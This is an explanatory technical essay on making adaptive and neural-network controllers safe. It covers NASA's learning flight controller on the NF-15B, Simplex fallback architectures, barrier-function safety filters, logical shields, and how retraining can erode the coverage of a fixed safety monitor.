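The network did less well when NASA simulated a jam in the left stabilator, one of the two horizontal tail surfaces. With the jam, a pitch command also made the aircraft roll. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes report in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* that learning generally improved the pitch response, but that one of the two pilots experienced *pilot-induced oscillations* in roll in two tests. In such oscillations, a pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft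 and make the motion worse.

To find the cause of the oscillation, investigators put the weights recorded in flight into a linear model and changed them individually. The largest contributor was a weight that fed the roll command into the pitch controls. Changing one of the roll network's weights from −0.15 to −0.5 would have restored a normal roll response. The network never made this change because the dead zone, which engineers had added to prevent harmful learning, removed all the roll errors that would have prompted it. A smaller dead zone might have let the network correct the oscillation, but would also have made it more sensitive to unimportant errors.

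The pilots were adapting too, which makes the comparison less certain. They rated the aircraft on the Cooper-Harper scale, from 1 (excellent) to 10 (loss of control). On a first flight with the jammed stabilator and no learning network, one pilot rated the aircraft 6 for approaching another aircraft and 5 for holding formation. On a later flight under the same conditions, the same pilot rated it 3 for both tasks.

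### Why bounded weights need not settle

Larson and colleagues cite a mathematical proof that the tracking error and the network's weights stay bounded. The flights were consistent with the proof, because a weight can keep changing indefinitely within its bounds.

The update law can keep a weight bounded. If |w| exceeds |b|/L, the term L·|Z|·w outweighs Z·b, and the weight shrinks. A weight that starts small therefore cannot exceed the largest value of |b|/L, provided the input stays bounded. Below that value, it can move in either direction whenever the error is outside the dead zone. The bound may be too high to be safe, since the aircraft could start to oscillate while every weight was well within it.

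A simpler learning rule shows why the weights need not reach their best values either. Suppose the network has one weight, and v is the difference between that weight and its best value. The tracking error e and the weight error v change according to

de/dt = −k·e − v·b

dv/dt = G·b·e

where k is the strength of the conventional controller. Now define V = e²/2 + v²/(2G), which combines both errors. Its rate of change is

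dV/dt = e·(−k·e − v·b) + v·b·e = −k·e²

V never increases, so neither the tracking error nor the error in the weight can grow without limit. But V decreases only while there is a tracking error. If the input falls to zero and the aircraft tracks perfectly, V stops decreasing and any error in the weight remains.

When a network has several weights, learning can stop at the wrong values even while the inputs are active. If two inputs are always equal, only the sum of their weights affects the output, so weights of 10 and −9 work as well as 0.5 and 0.5. If the inputs later differ, the first pair can produce a badly wrong correction. Something similar may have happened with the jammed stabilator, because the pilots unconsciously moved the stick diagonally to compensate, which made some of the pitch and roll signals move together.

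Real networks also cannot represent the necessary correction exactly. If a small mismatch ε remains, dV/dt becomes −k·e² + e·ε, which can be positive when the tracking error e is small. The aircraft may then follow commands well while the network's weights drift. Emami and colleagues explain that this drift can continue indefinitely without further protection.

To make the weights settle near their best values, the inputs have to be *persistently exciting*. This means that, over every period of some fixed length T, they vary enough for the learning rule to distinguish the effects of all the weights. For a list of inputs b, the condition is

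∫ b·bᵀ dt ≥ α·I

over every such period, where α is a positive number and I is the identity matrix. In the example with two equal inputs, the condition fails however much those inputs vary. Engineers may deliberately disturb a system at the start to help its weights converge. In ordinary operation, however, a good controller reduces errors quickly and so leaves the network less variation to learn from.

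### Changes since the first F-15 flights

NASA flew an improved network on the same aircraft, which it retired in January 2009. Burken and colleagues removed the input that had made the weights grow in one direction, and replaced the many dead zones with one per axis. They also slowed learning during large manoeuvres and multiplied every weight by a number below 1 in each cycle. This *weight decay* limits growth, but it can shrink a correct weight when there is no error to restore it.

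In turns with a jammed stabilator, the largest roll-rate error was about 14 degrees per second both without learning and with the old network, but 7 with the new one. The pilots' average rating for holding formation precisely was 4 without learning, 5 with the old network and 3 with the new one. Burken and colleagues caution that a definitive comparison would need more ratings.

Gupta, Guenther and colleagues developed a tool that calculates a confidence interval around the network's output during operation. In a simulation of a canard failure, the interval widened after the failure and narrowed as the network adapted. A safety monitor could use the interval's width to decide when to rely less on the network. But a narrow interval does not mean that the aircraft has enough stability margin, and that margin shrank in the second frequency sweep.

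The F-15 results also influenced a project NASA began in 2009 to develop adaptive controllers that were simpler and easier to verify. Adaptive control has since reached NASA's Space Launch System rocket, as VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues (2023) describe in *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control on NASA's Space Launch*.

The protections that Emami and colleagues describe in their 2026 book still include dead zones, weight limits and terms that pull weights towards zero. Dead zones and weight limits depend on bounds that engineers may not know in advance. A pull of constant strength also moves good weights away from their values, so some designs, like the F-15's, weaken it as the error shrinks. In a quadcopter simulation in the book, some weights apparently settled while others kept oscillating.

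In more recent flight tests, researchers have paid closer attention to when a controller learns and what data it learns from. Between November 2022 and December 2023, Konatala, Müller and colleagues tested a learning controller on a Cessna Citation II, a small passenger jet (*Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control*, 2024). The controller used a linear model, not a deep network, to predict how the aircraft would respond near its current state. It refitted this model repeatedly and used it to choose control movements that kept tracking error and control effort low.

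Before the controller took over, a program moved the control surfaces in a set pattern to produce informative data. In one version, the program then froze the model's parameters, trained the controller for 40 seconds, and froze the controller before using it. This resembles small-scale periodic retraining, although no engineer checked the result before use. In the other version, the model and the controller kept learning throughout the flight.

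Of 36 trials, 29 met the design specifications. Four of the first eight failed, two of them with a fitted model that had the wrong signs and so predicted responses in the wrong direction. After changes to the method, 12 of 13 trials succeeded in August 2023, including the first with continuous learning, and 13 of 15 succeeded in December.

Both December failures occurred when the crew extended the flaps to 40 degrees while the controller was learning. The controller had worked when the flaps were changed to 15 degrees, and when they were already at 40 degrees before learning began. The two failures are important even though there were only two, because sudden changes in the aircraft are the main reason to learn in flight. The researchers did not test an engine failure or assess how well the controller handled turbulence. As of 2024, the US aviation regulator had not certified any adaptive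 flight control system.

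## Fallback controllers and filters on actions

NASA's floating limiter held back every large, sustained command from the network, including commands that a damaged aircraft might have needed. If engineers can calculate which commands would put the system in a state it could not recover from, they can block or change only those.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the *Simplex architecture*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed. A high-performance controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the machine, although nobody has proved it safe. A *fallback controller* is simpler and less capable, but engineers trust it to keep the machine safe. A safety monitor applies a rule for switching between the two controllers.

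*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a system of this type on F-16 fighters, with a human pilot in place of the network. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet (5,200 metres) to below 8,000 feet (2,400 metres) in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicted a crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet (900 metres) above the ground.

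The safety argument for Simplex depends on the fallback controller and the switching rule, not on what the network does, so it still holds when the network's weights change, even under online learning. By contrast, the proof about the collision-avoidance networks covered only one set of weights. Hobbs and colleagues still want engineers to have some confidence in the main controller rather than rely on the fallback alone.

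### Which states are still recoverable?

A machine can be doomed before it has broken any rule. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. They distinguish the *constraint set*, which contains all states that break no rule at present, from the *safe set*. If x is the state of the machine (for a car, its position and speed), the constraint set is

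C = {x : φ(x) ≥ 0}

where φ(x) is a quantity that becomes negative when the machine breaks the rule, such as the distance to the wall. A safe set S is a part of C that the machine never has to leave:

if x(t₀) is in S, then x(t) is in S for all t ≥ t₀

provided that the fallback controller is in charge from time t₀. The size of S depends on that controller. One that can steer around obstacles can rescue a car from more states than one that only brakes.

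Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at a speed v of 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and the fallback controller brakes at a deceleration a of 8 metres per second squared. The car needs v²/(2a) = 400/16 = 25 metres to stop. The safe set therefore contains the states in which the distance to the obstacle is at least v²/16.

Switching at the edge of the safe set is too late, because the monitor checks the car only once per control step, here every 0.1 seconds. At 26 metres the car is still inside the set. If the monitor lets the network hold the speed for another step, the car is 24 metres away at the next check. Even with full braking, it then crashes at √(400 − 2 × 8 × 24) = 4 metres per second, or 14 km/h.

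The monitor therefore has to predict the next state. The car covers 2 metres in one step, so the network may keep control for another step only if at least 27 metres are left. If the network could make the car accelerate at 3 metres per second squared during that step, the minimum would be 27.8 metres.

The safe set is easy to write down for this car, but often impossible to calculate in advance for a machine with many variables. The monitor can instead simulate the fallback controller from the predicted next state and check that the machine would reach a small *backup set* of states known to be safe, such as standing still, without breaking a rule on the way. The prediction becomes less reliable the longer the manoeuvre takes. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three methods of this kind by the states in which each one leaves the original command unchanged.

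Engineers also have to decide when the network gets control back. In the original Simplex design, it stayed disconnected until someone re-enabled it. If it regained control as soon as the car re-entered the safe set, the two controllers might alternate rapidly, which can wear out machinery. Designers usually prevent this by requiring a larger margin to return control than to take it away.

Users may also switch off a monitor that intervenes too early. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch Auto GCAS off. Its developers therefore measured when pilots thought a recovery was due, and designed the system to act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained to avoid a crash. They ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions.

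### Making the smallest correction

A switch replaces the network's whole command, even if a slight change would be enough. A *safety filter* can instead send the machine the safe command closest to the one the network proposed. It does this by solving an optimisation problem at every control step:

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² over all u in U

subject to ḣ(x, u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

Here u_des is the network's command, u is the command the filter sends, and U is the set of commands the machine can carry out. ‖u − u_des‖² is the squared difference between the two commands, summed over steering, braking and other controls. The function h(x) is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside, and ḣ(x, u) is the rate at which h changes in state x under command u. The function α is zero when h is zero and increases with h.

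The second line is the *barrier condition*. It lets h fall quickly when the machine is far from the edge of the safe set, and more slowly as the machine gets closer. At the edge, h cannot fall at all, so the machine cannot leave the set. For many machines the condition is linear in u, so the problem is a *quadratic program*, which computers can solve quickly.

For the car, let d be the distance to the obstacle, v the speed, and u the acceleration, which is negative when the car brakes and lies between −8 and 3. The safe set is the one from the braking example, so

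h = d − v²/16

The distance shrinks at rate v and the speed changes at rate u, which gives ḣ = −v − v·u/8. With α(h) = γh, where γ is a positive constant, the barrier condition becomes

u ≤ −8 + 8γh/v

For a car at 20 metres per second and γ = 1 per second, the limits are as follows.

| Distance left | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 45 m | 20 | 0 (constant speed) |
| 35 m | 10 | −4 m/s² |
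| 27 m | 2 | −7.2 m/s² |
| 25 m | 0 | −8 m/s² (full braking) |

If the network proposes a constant speed at 35 metres, the filter makes the car brake at 4 metres per second squared. If the network is already braking at 5, the filter changes nothing.

The choice of γ determines how early the filter acts. With γ = 10, the car may hold its speed until 27 metres are left, where the Simplex rule would switch to full braking. A smaller γ gives gentler braking but more unnecessary interventions. With γ = 0, h could never fall, and the car would have to brake fully however far away the obstacle was. Some earlier methods required that h never fall. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, relaxed this requirement and proved that the machine still stays in the safe set.

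The method works only if h accounts for the machine's motion. If an engineer set h = d, its rate of change would be −v, which does not contain u, so the filter could not compare one acceleration with another. Every safe state must also have a permitted command. This car always has one, because full braking keeps h constant. For a more complicated machine, finding a suitable h is the hard part. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) notes that many demonstrations of such methods involve small or nearly linear systems that stay well away from their limits.

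### Shields for logical rules

Some safety requirements are rules about discrete events, such as "a lift never moves with its doors open". A *shield* blocks or replaces actions that would break such a rule or make a later violation unavoidable.

For example, a warehouse robot might move between squares on a floor, use one unit of battery charge per move, and be required never to run out of charge away from its charger. To build the shield, a program first forbids every state in which the battery is empty and the robot is away from the charger. It then forbids every state from which all available moves lead to a forbidden state, and repeats this step until it finds no more. This step rules out being two squares from the charger with one unit of charge still left.

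The unmarked states are the safe set, and the shield allows only moves that stay within it. If the robot has six units of charge and is five squares from the charger, it may move closer. Moving away would leave it six squares from the charger with five units, so the shield blocks that move.

Engineers write these rules in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "until". They also need a model of how each action changes the state. The original shields required a finite list of states and actions, so a continuous system such as a car first needs a simplified description, and the guarantee depends on how accurate that description is. Zheng and colleagues suggest combining shields with Simplex, so that the shield handles individual bad actions and the fallback controller takes over if the assumptions behind the network's use no longer hold.

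### Three versions of Simplex for learning systems

The original Simplex design does not correct a network that has triggered a switch to the fallback controller. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, retrain the network and then hand control back to it. Cao, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine*, also use the fallback controller to teach the network. Engineers may also be unable to prove that the fallback controller is safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace that proof with checks during operation.

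| Design | What engineers must be able to trust | What it guarantees if they can |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Simplex | A proven fallback controller, the model of the machine and full knowledge of its state | The machine stays safe whatever the network does |
| Black-Box Simplex | The run-time check, the model and a safe plan at the start | The machine stays safe even if both controllers are faulty |
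| Continual learning machine | The fallback controller's equations, with a bound on their error | The machine stays within a safety envelope at every stage of learning |

#### Neural Simplex

In Neural Simplex, the network keeps producing commands while the fallback controller runs the machine. A simulation calculates where each command would have led, and reinforcement learning penalises those that would have taken the machine out of the recoverable states. Phan and colleagues avoid training the network to copy the fallback controller because that might reduce performance, and a network trained on corrected actions can come to depend on the correction.

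The network learns online, but its weights change only while the fallback controller is in charge. It gets control back when a simulation predicts that the network will not trigger another switch soon, or when the machine is far enough from danger.

Phan and colleagues tested the design on a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 metres per second. At that speed, the fallback controller took over if the next step would bring an obstacle within 0.41 metres. The rover had to be at least 0.81 metres from every obstacle before the network regained control.

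The fallback controller took over in 456 of 10,000 drives, which provided about 71,000 retraining updates. Phan and colleagues tested the network without the fallback controller from 1,000 starting points, before and after retraining. The number of runs with an unrecoverable move fell from 100 to 8, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Ordinary training on three million more samples helped less. However, the 12 obstacles always stayed in the same places, so some of the improvement may come from practice with that one layout.

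The other main test was a simulated artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. A controller cannot remove insulin it has already delivered, so the fallback controller can only turn the pump off. The monitor has to switch to the fallback early enough that turning the pump off will still keep blood sugar from falling too low.

Phan and colleagues deliberately started with a badly trained network. It triggered a switch to the fallback controller in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. Without the fallback, the original network led to an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs, and the retrained network in none. The simulation gave the controllers complete information about the patient's condition, which a real device would have to estimate.

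#### Black-Box Simplex

Black-Box Simplex keeps a safe plan in reserve. At each step, the fallback controller proposes a plan that begins with the network's command and ends in a state where the machine will remain safe. A checking program simulates the whole plan. If the plan is safe, the program stores it and carries out the first command. If the plan is unsafe or the check takes too long, the machine continues with the plan from the previous step.

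In the braking example, each plan would be to follow the network for one step and then brake to a standstill. At 28 metres the check succeeds, because the car would start braking at 26 metres. At 26 metres the check fails, because the car would not start braking until 24 metres. The car therefore follows the stored plan and brakes from 26 metres.

The proof of safety follows the same logic. The machine starts with a safe plan, and at each step the checking program either keeps the current plan or replaces it with another safe one, so the machine is always following a safe plan. The proof holds even if both controllers are faulty, provided the checking program never accepts an unsafe plan. That depends on an accurate model of the machine and its disturbances.

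In one simulation, 12 robots crossed a circle to the opposite side. The checking program rejected ten plans. All the robots arrived, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, just above the minimum allowed distance of 1.7. In a similar case with seven robots, checks that allowed for errors in position or motion took about 2 milliseconds.

Mehmood and colleagues also simulated groups of F-16s. For the fallback controller, they used the early ACAS Xu networks in which Bak and Tran found collisions, adapting them from pairs of aircraft to groups. With the networks alone controlling three aircraft, two came within 175 feet (53 metres) of each other. Under Black-Box Simplex, with a required separation of 1,500 feet (457 metres), the closest approach was 1,602 feet (488 metres). With 15 aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision, while Black-Box Simplex kept every pair at least 1,500.5 feet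 apart.

The extra checks can also reduce unnecessary intervention. With the networks alone, four aircraft stayed at least 5,342 feet (1,628 metres) apart but deviated much further from their direct routes than with Black-Box Simplex, which let them come as close as 1,600 feet.

These results do not show that the method is fast enough for 15 real aircraft. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, and the system chose new commands every two seconds. A single processor handling all 15 in turn could therefore simulate only about seven seconds of flight for each aircraft between decisions, while flying straight across the starting circle takes nearly two minutes. Faster code or more processors could help. Without them, the system would remain safe in theory but might keep rejecting new plans and leave the aircraft flying in circles.

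#### A fallback controller that teaches

Cao and colleagues call the network the student and the fallback controller the teacher. The student's output is a correction to a simple fixed controller, much like the network's output on the F-15. The teacher uses equations of motion, which it updates with current measurements.

The monitor calculates sᵀPs, where s lists the machine's deviations from its target state and P is a matrix that weights them. The machine is inside its safety envelope if the result is at most 1. In tests on a four-legged robot, the teacher took over when the result reached 0.65 and kept control for ten steps. The teacher's actions replaced the student's in the training examples stored during those steps, so the student learned from what the teacher did.

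The guarantee requires a bound on how quickly the error in the teacher's equations can change as the machine moves. The takeover threshold must also leave enough margin for any action the student can take in a single step.

Cao and colleagues trained the student in simulation at 0.6 metres per second, then had the real robot walk at 0.35. The student alone did not keep the robot within its safety limits, but with the teacher, the robot stayed within them in the runs they show, including the first. After 20 runs of 15 seconds each, they switched the teacher off, and their video shows the robot still walking safely. In a simulation of a pole balancing on a cart, the teacher also kept the system safe when the friction was outside the range used in training. The results are encouraging, but a few runs on one robot are not enough to estimate how often the method would fail.

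Phan and colleagues expected that imitating the fallback controller would reduce performance, while Cao and colleagues found that learning was faster and steadier with the teacher's examples than without a teacher. They did not compare imitation with penalties for unsafe actions, so the experiments do not show which method is better.

### Two physical tests from 2025

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), Nesti, Salamini and colleagues tested Simplex on a pendulum and a wheeled rover. In both, the network ran in one isolated part of the computer, and the monitor and fallback controller ran in another. As with the F-15's limiter, a fault in the network's software could not disable the protection.

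The pendulum was a pole attached to the end of a rotating arm, and a small network kept it upright. The monitor calculated an instability index from the angles and speeds of the pole and the arm. The fallback controller took over when the index reached 1 and returned control to the network when the index fell below 0.1. When the researchers pushed the pendulum hard enough for the network to start losing control, the fallback controller restored the pendulum's balance.

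To save computing time, Nesti and colleagues left out the one-step prediction, so the monitor switched only after the pendulum had left the estimated safe set. They relied on the true safe set being considerably larger than the estimate. The shortcut caused no failures, but they acknowledge that the design lacks the guarantee that the braking example requires.

The rover drove along a corridor about 20 metres long, using a camera and lidar. The monitor limited its speed to 1.5 metres per second near an obstacle and to 1 metre per second when the rover got closer. At the shortest distance, the monitor stopped the rover, and a person had to approve a restart. Nesti and colleagues set the distances by experiment because the wheels slipped on the smooth floor. In a test at the rover's top speed of about 3 metres per second, the monitor stopped it before it hit a wall.

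When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor ordered a stop within 0.1 seconds. In a simulated cyberattack, the researchers doubled the network's speed commands. The rover began to weave, but the speed limits kept it from colliding, and it reached the end of the corridor without an emergency stop. The researchers had made the side limits less cautious than the front ones because wider margins would have caused many needless stops in a corridor only two metres wide.

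### What the guarantee depends on

#### A correct model of the machine

The braking example assumes that the car can decelerate at 8 metres per second squared. If a wet road allows only 4, the car needs 50 metres to stop. A car that started braking 27 metres from the obstacle would hit it at about 49 km/h, even though the monitor had followed its rule.

Engineers can allow for a range of conditions by requiring safety under the worst of them. For this car, that would mean keeping 52 metres in reserve instead of 27, even on dry roads. The guarantee would still fail on ice if the range did not include it.

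A model of the system is even harder to obtain when the system includes people. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) proposes extending safety filters to conversations. In its example, an AI assistant would change its advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl before the user could choose a dangerous one. Such a filter would have to predict what a person will do after reading a sentence, and we have no equations for that comparable to those for a braking car.

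#### A trustworthy estimate of the state

A filter needs the distance to the obstacle, which often comes from a learned component. In *SEO* (2023), for example, the safety filter for a driving system uses state estimates from the system's own models. If the detector misses an obstacle, the filter won't act to avoid it, and the car may hit it at 72 km/h. Zheng and colleagues similarly note that when a system misses a pedestrian, its later reasoning can be formally correct but based on incorrect information about the scene.

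If the planner and the filter use the same detector, one detection error can make both fail. Nesti and colleagues reduced this risk by using only lidar for the safety monitor and the fallback controller, because lidar measures distance directly, without a learned component. However, the network used the same lidar, so a lidar fault could still affect both the network and the fallback controller.

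#### Enough time

The pendulum's controller had 4 milliseconds for each step. In 10,000 measurements, the slowest exchange between the two parts of the computer, including the network's calculation, took 3.976 milliseconds, which left almost no margin. The monitor could also detect a late command and use the fallback controller instead.

A delay in the safety filter is more serious than a delay in the neural network, because a filter that has not finished its calculation cannot correct the current command. The optimisation problem that a filter must solve may also have no solution. Black-Box Simplex handles both cases by keeping a plan that it has already checked. Other designs need a fallback controller that is always ready.

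#### A safe state to retreat to

Ground vehicles can often stop, and some drones can hover or land, but stopping is not always safe. If a car stops on a motorway to avoid an obstacle, a lorry may hit it from behind. The guarantee covers such dangers only if the model includes them.

Aeroplanes cannot stop in the air and can circle only until they run low on fuel, so circling mainly gives people time to intervene. A spacecraft can have a more lasting fallback, because some orbits keep it at a safe distance without using any fuel. An artificial pancreas has only a temporary one. Turning off the pump protects against low blood sugar, but a person with type 1 diabetes cannot go without insulin for long.

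Some tasks have no suitable fallback while they are under way. Auto GCAS does not act during landing, when the aircraft has to approach the ground, or during aerial refuelling, when a sudden pull-up could also endanger the tanker. A surgical robot that stops while closing an artery may leave the patient bleeding. In the earlier hospital example, a doctor who does not treat a high-risk patient leaves the risk in place, but treatment may have harmful side effects. For such tasks, a filter can enforce limits such as a maximum dose, but it cannot guarantee a safe outcome.

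## How learning can weaken a fixed safety monitor

Many safety monitors come without the kind of proof that supports Simplex and safety filters. Engineers test them instead and measure their *coverage*, the share of dangerous situations that the monitor detects and resolves. If a car maker keeps retraining the driving network but leaves the monitor alone, a simple calculation looks attractive:

accident rate = hazard rate × (1 − coverage)

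Here the hazard rate is how often the network gets the car into a situation that would end in a crash without the monitor. If this happens once per 100,000 km and coverage is 99 percent, the car crashes once per 10 million km. Engineers would measure coverage once and remeasure only the hazard rate after each retraining.

This would save much of the testing. To show with 95 percent confidence that an event happens less than once in a given distance, a car has to drive about three times that distance without the event. Testing the accident rate directly would therefore take 30 million km without an accident. Testing the two factors separately would take roughly 300,000 km without a hazard, plus 300 simulated hazards, all of which the monitor resolves.

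*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) calls this solution illusory, because a monitor's coverage depends on which hazards the network creates. Suppose a monitor brakes in time in 90 percent of the cases where the network reacts too slowly to a stopped vehicle, but in only 20 percent of the cases where the network pulls out in front of crossing traffic. The table compares three versions of the network, with rates per million km.

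| Version | Stopped-vehicle hazards | Crossing-traffic hazards | Coverage | Accidents | Accidents predicted from version 1's coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 83 percent | 17 | 17 |
| 2 | 30 | 10 | 72.5 percent | 11 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 30 | 20 | 62 percent | 19 | 8.5 |

Version 2 reacts better to stopped vehicles and is no worse at junctions. Coverage falls because the remaining hazards are harder for the monitor to catch, but the car still becomes safer, though by less than the calculation predicts. Version 3 creates half as many hazards as version 1 but has more accidents, because it gets into crossing-traffic hazards twice as often. Without a monitor, version 3 would have half as many accidents as version 1.

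### A better driver in a more dangerous car

Terrosi and colleagues looked for this effect in CARLA, a simulator of city traffic. They trained a network to drive from camera data and saved five checkpoints during training. Their monitor had no learned parts. It used two successive lidar measurements to estimate the distance and relative speed of objects ahead, and triggered emergency braking if the car was about to get too close to one.

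Each checkpoint drove the same 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 trips, four levels of traffic and four random variations. The car first drove without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. The researchers then replayed each run with the monitor on, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash, because an earlier false alarm might have slowed the car and avoided the crash by luck. This method leaves out crashes that the monitor might cause, for example when a car behind cannot stop in time.

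With twice the usual number of vehicles, checkpoints 2 and 5 compared as follows.

| | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Coverage | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.1725 | 0.204 |

Without the monitor, checkpoint 5 crashed 26 percent less often than checkpoint 2, but with the monitor it crashed 18 percent more often. The monitor prevented about 0.52 crashes per km with checkpoint 2 and 0.31 with checkpoint 5. The extra training had mostly removed crashes that the monitor would have prevented, and added some that it could not prevent.

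An engineer who reused the old coverage would have predicted 0.51 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.1275 crashes per km for the new car, but the actual rate was 0.204. The same mistake makes the predicted accident rate, averaged over all four traffic levels, 39 percent too low.

The complete car crashed more with checkpoint 5 than with checkpoint 2 at every traffic level, but in the lightest traffic the difference was only 4 percent, which could easily be chance. Checkpoint 5 was still better than checkpoint 1 at every level, with or without the monitor.

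The networks drove very badly. Even the best checkpoint, driving on its own in the lightest traffic, crashed about once every 3.4 km. Terrosi and colleagues deliberately used an immature network so that they could count many crashes, and they warn that the numbers do not carry over to real cars. They argue that the experiment proves the effect exists but does not show how common it is, so a safety argument cannot assume that it is rare. The experiment does not appear to have been replicated since 2022, so the evidence is still limited to five checkpoints in one simulator.

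### Can a network come to depend on its filter?

The training in that experiment did not use the monitor's alerts, so the network could not adapt to the monitor. A safety filter that is active during training can cause a different problem. If the filter replaces a dangerous action with a safe one, reinforcement learning may reward the network for the safe action, even though the filter supplied it.

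To study this, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained 880 networks for *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022). They trained each of 88 setups with ten random seeds, which fix the chance elements of training, such as the network's starting weights. In their main task, a spacecraft starts 100 to 150 metres from another and has to arrive within 20 metres at no more than 0.2 metres per second. The filter enforces a speed limit that falls as the spacecraft approaches, from about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres to 0.24 at 20 metres. A network that never learns to slow down could therefore still dock, as long as the filter slows the spacecraft.

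After training, the researchers tested each network 100 times with the filter and 100 times without it. The table gives results for one training algorithm, PPO, and includes only Simplex-type filters. Some simulate the fallback controller to determine when to switch to it ("simulated backup" in the table), and others use a safe set calculated in advance. The penalty is a small deduction from the reward whenever the filter intervenes.

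| Task and filter | Penalty in training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, simulated backup | No | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| Docking in 2D, simulated backup | No | 92 percent | 34 percent |
| Docking in 2D, simulated backup | Yes | 73 percent | 46 percent |
| Docking in 2D, safe set calculated in advance | No | 85 percent | 83 percent |
| Docking in 2D, safe set calculated in advance | Yes | 88 percent | 89 percent |
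| Docking in 3D, simulated backup | No | 50 percent | 44 percent |
| Docking in 3D, simulated backup | Yes | 89 percent | 92 percent |

In one setup, success fell from 92 to 34 percent when the researchers removed the filter, but in most others it barely changed. In the setup with the large drop, the penalty reduced the dependence but did not remove it, and success with the filter also fell. Even within a setup, some networks became dependent and others did not, although they differed only in their random seed. Testing one network therefore cannot show whether another trained in the same way will need its filter.

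A high success rate can also hide unsafe behavior. Networks trained with a safe set calculated in advance and no penalty still docked in 83 percent of runs without the filter, but they broke a speed limit on about 155 of the 230 steps in an average run. Networks trained with the penalty broke one on about 1 step in 700. The filter was not the cause, since networks trained with neither a filter nor a penalty also broke the limits on about half their steps, and nothing in their training had given them a reason to slow down.

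Recording the filter's action in the training data instead of the network's worked badly with PPO. In 2D docking with the safe set calculated in advance, networks trained this way never docked, with or without the filter. Hamilton and colleagues suspect that the corrections kept the networks from trying alternatives. This result supports Phan and colleagues' decision not to train their network to copy the fallback controller, but the walking robot in the last section did learn from its fallback controller's actions. Hamilton and colleagues' pendulum networks also learned well from corrected actions when trained with another algorithm, SAC. The outcome evidently depends on the task and the algorithm.

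In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained networks to choose both a command and how long to hold it. Holding commands for longer reduces communication but leaves the machine uncorrected for longer. When they removed the filter and its penalty from training, the average holding time fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds for a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 for a pole on a cart, and from 0.281 to 0.222 for a simulated drone moving in a vertical plane. The drone also strayed about three times as far sideways. In a 3D drone simulation, the holding time hardly changed, but the drone tilted about twice as much.

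Haroon and colleagues seem to have compared networks trained with the filter and networks trained without it, using three seeds for the simpler machines. The results therefore indicate how much a filter can help training, not what happens when a trained network loses its filter. In the best checkpoints of the penalised networks, the filter intervened on at most 2 percent of steps. A penalty without a filter was a poor substitute, since the drone in the vertical plane then exceeded its tilt limit on 35 percent of steps.

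A network's dependence on its safety filter matters less if the filter is never removed. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a network trained without knowledge of its filter can eventually perform as well as one trained to account for the safety constraints. The proof requires a filter that always keeps the machine in the safe set. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains robots for a competitive game to choose tactics that avoid filter interventions. It describes using the same filter in training and operation as critical.

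That design is reasonable, but an engineer can no longer count on the network as a separate protection if the filter fails. Unlike a network trained to act alone, it did not have to learn the safe behaviour itself. Replacing the filter may also mean retraining the network.

### Monitoring perception without the right answer

A monitor can check a car's movements by comparing distances and speeds with fixed rules. Checking an obstacle detector is harder, because verifying its output directly would require another way to determine what is in front of the car, which would make the detector nearly unnecessary. In practice, monitors for these detectors look for indirect signs of error.

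Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort these monitors by what they check. Some check whether the system is within the conditions its designers specified, such as a range of weather or brightness. Others check whether an input resembles the training data, and a third group tries to predict whether the monitored network will fail on a given input. The researchers tried all three on a network that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing, and they regard the approaches as complementary.

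Engineers can detect unfamiliar pictures by training a second network to compress and rebuild the training pictures. If it rebuilds a new picture badly, the picture probably differs from the training data. Another method records which of the detector's units are active on the training pictures and raises an alarm when a new picture produces a different pattern.

But Ferreira and colleagues point out that a network can handle some unfamiliar inputs well and fail on familiar ones. They add that two networks trained on the same pictures may learn different features, so a picture that the second network rebuilds easily may still mislead the detector. The evidence on which methods work is also contradictory. In an earlier study, Ferreira and others tested several published methods, and some did badly despite good results in the original papers.

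Retraining a detector changes how its units respond, so a monitor that compares patterns of activity inside the detector needs new reference patterns for each checkpoint. A monitor that checks only the pictures can stay as it is, but its alarms may no longer match the new detector's weaknesses.

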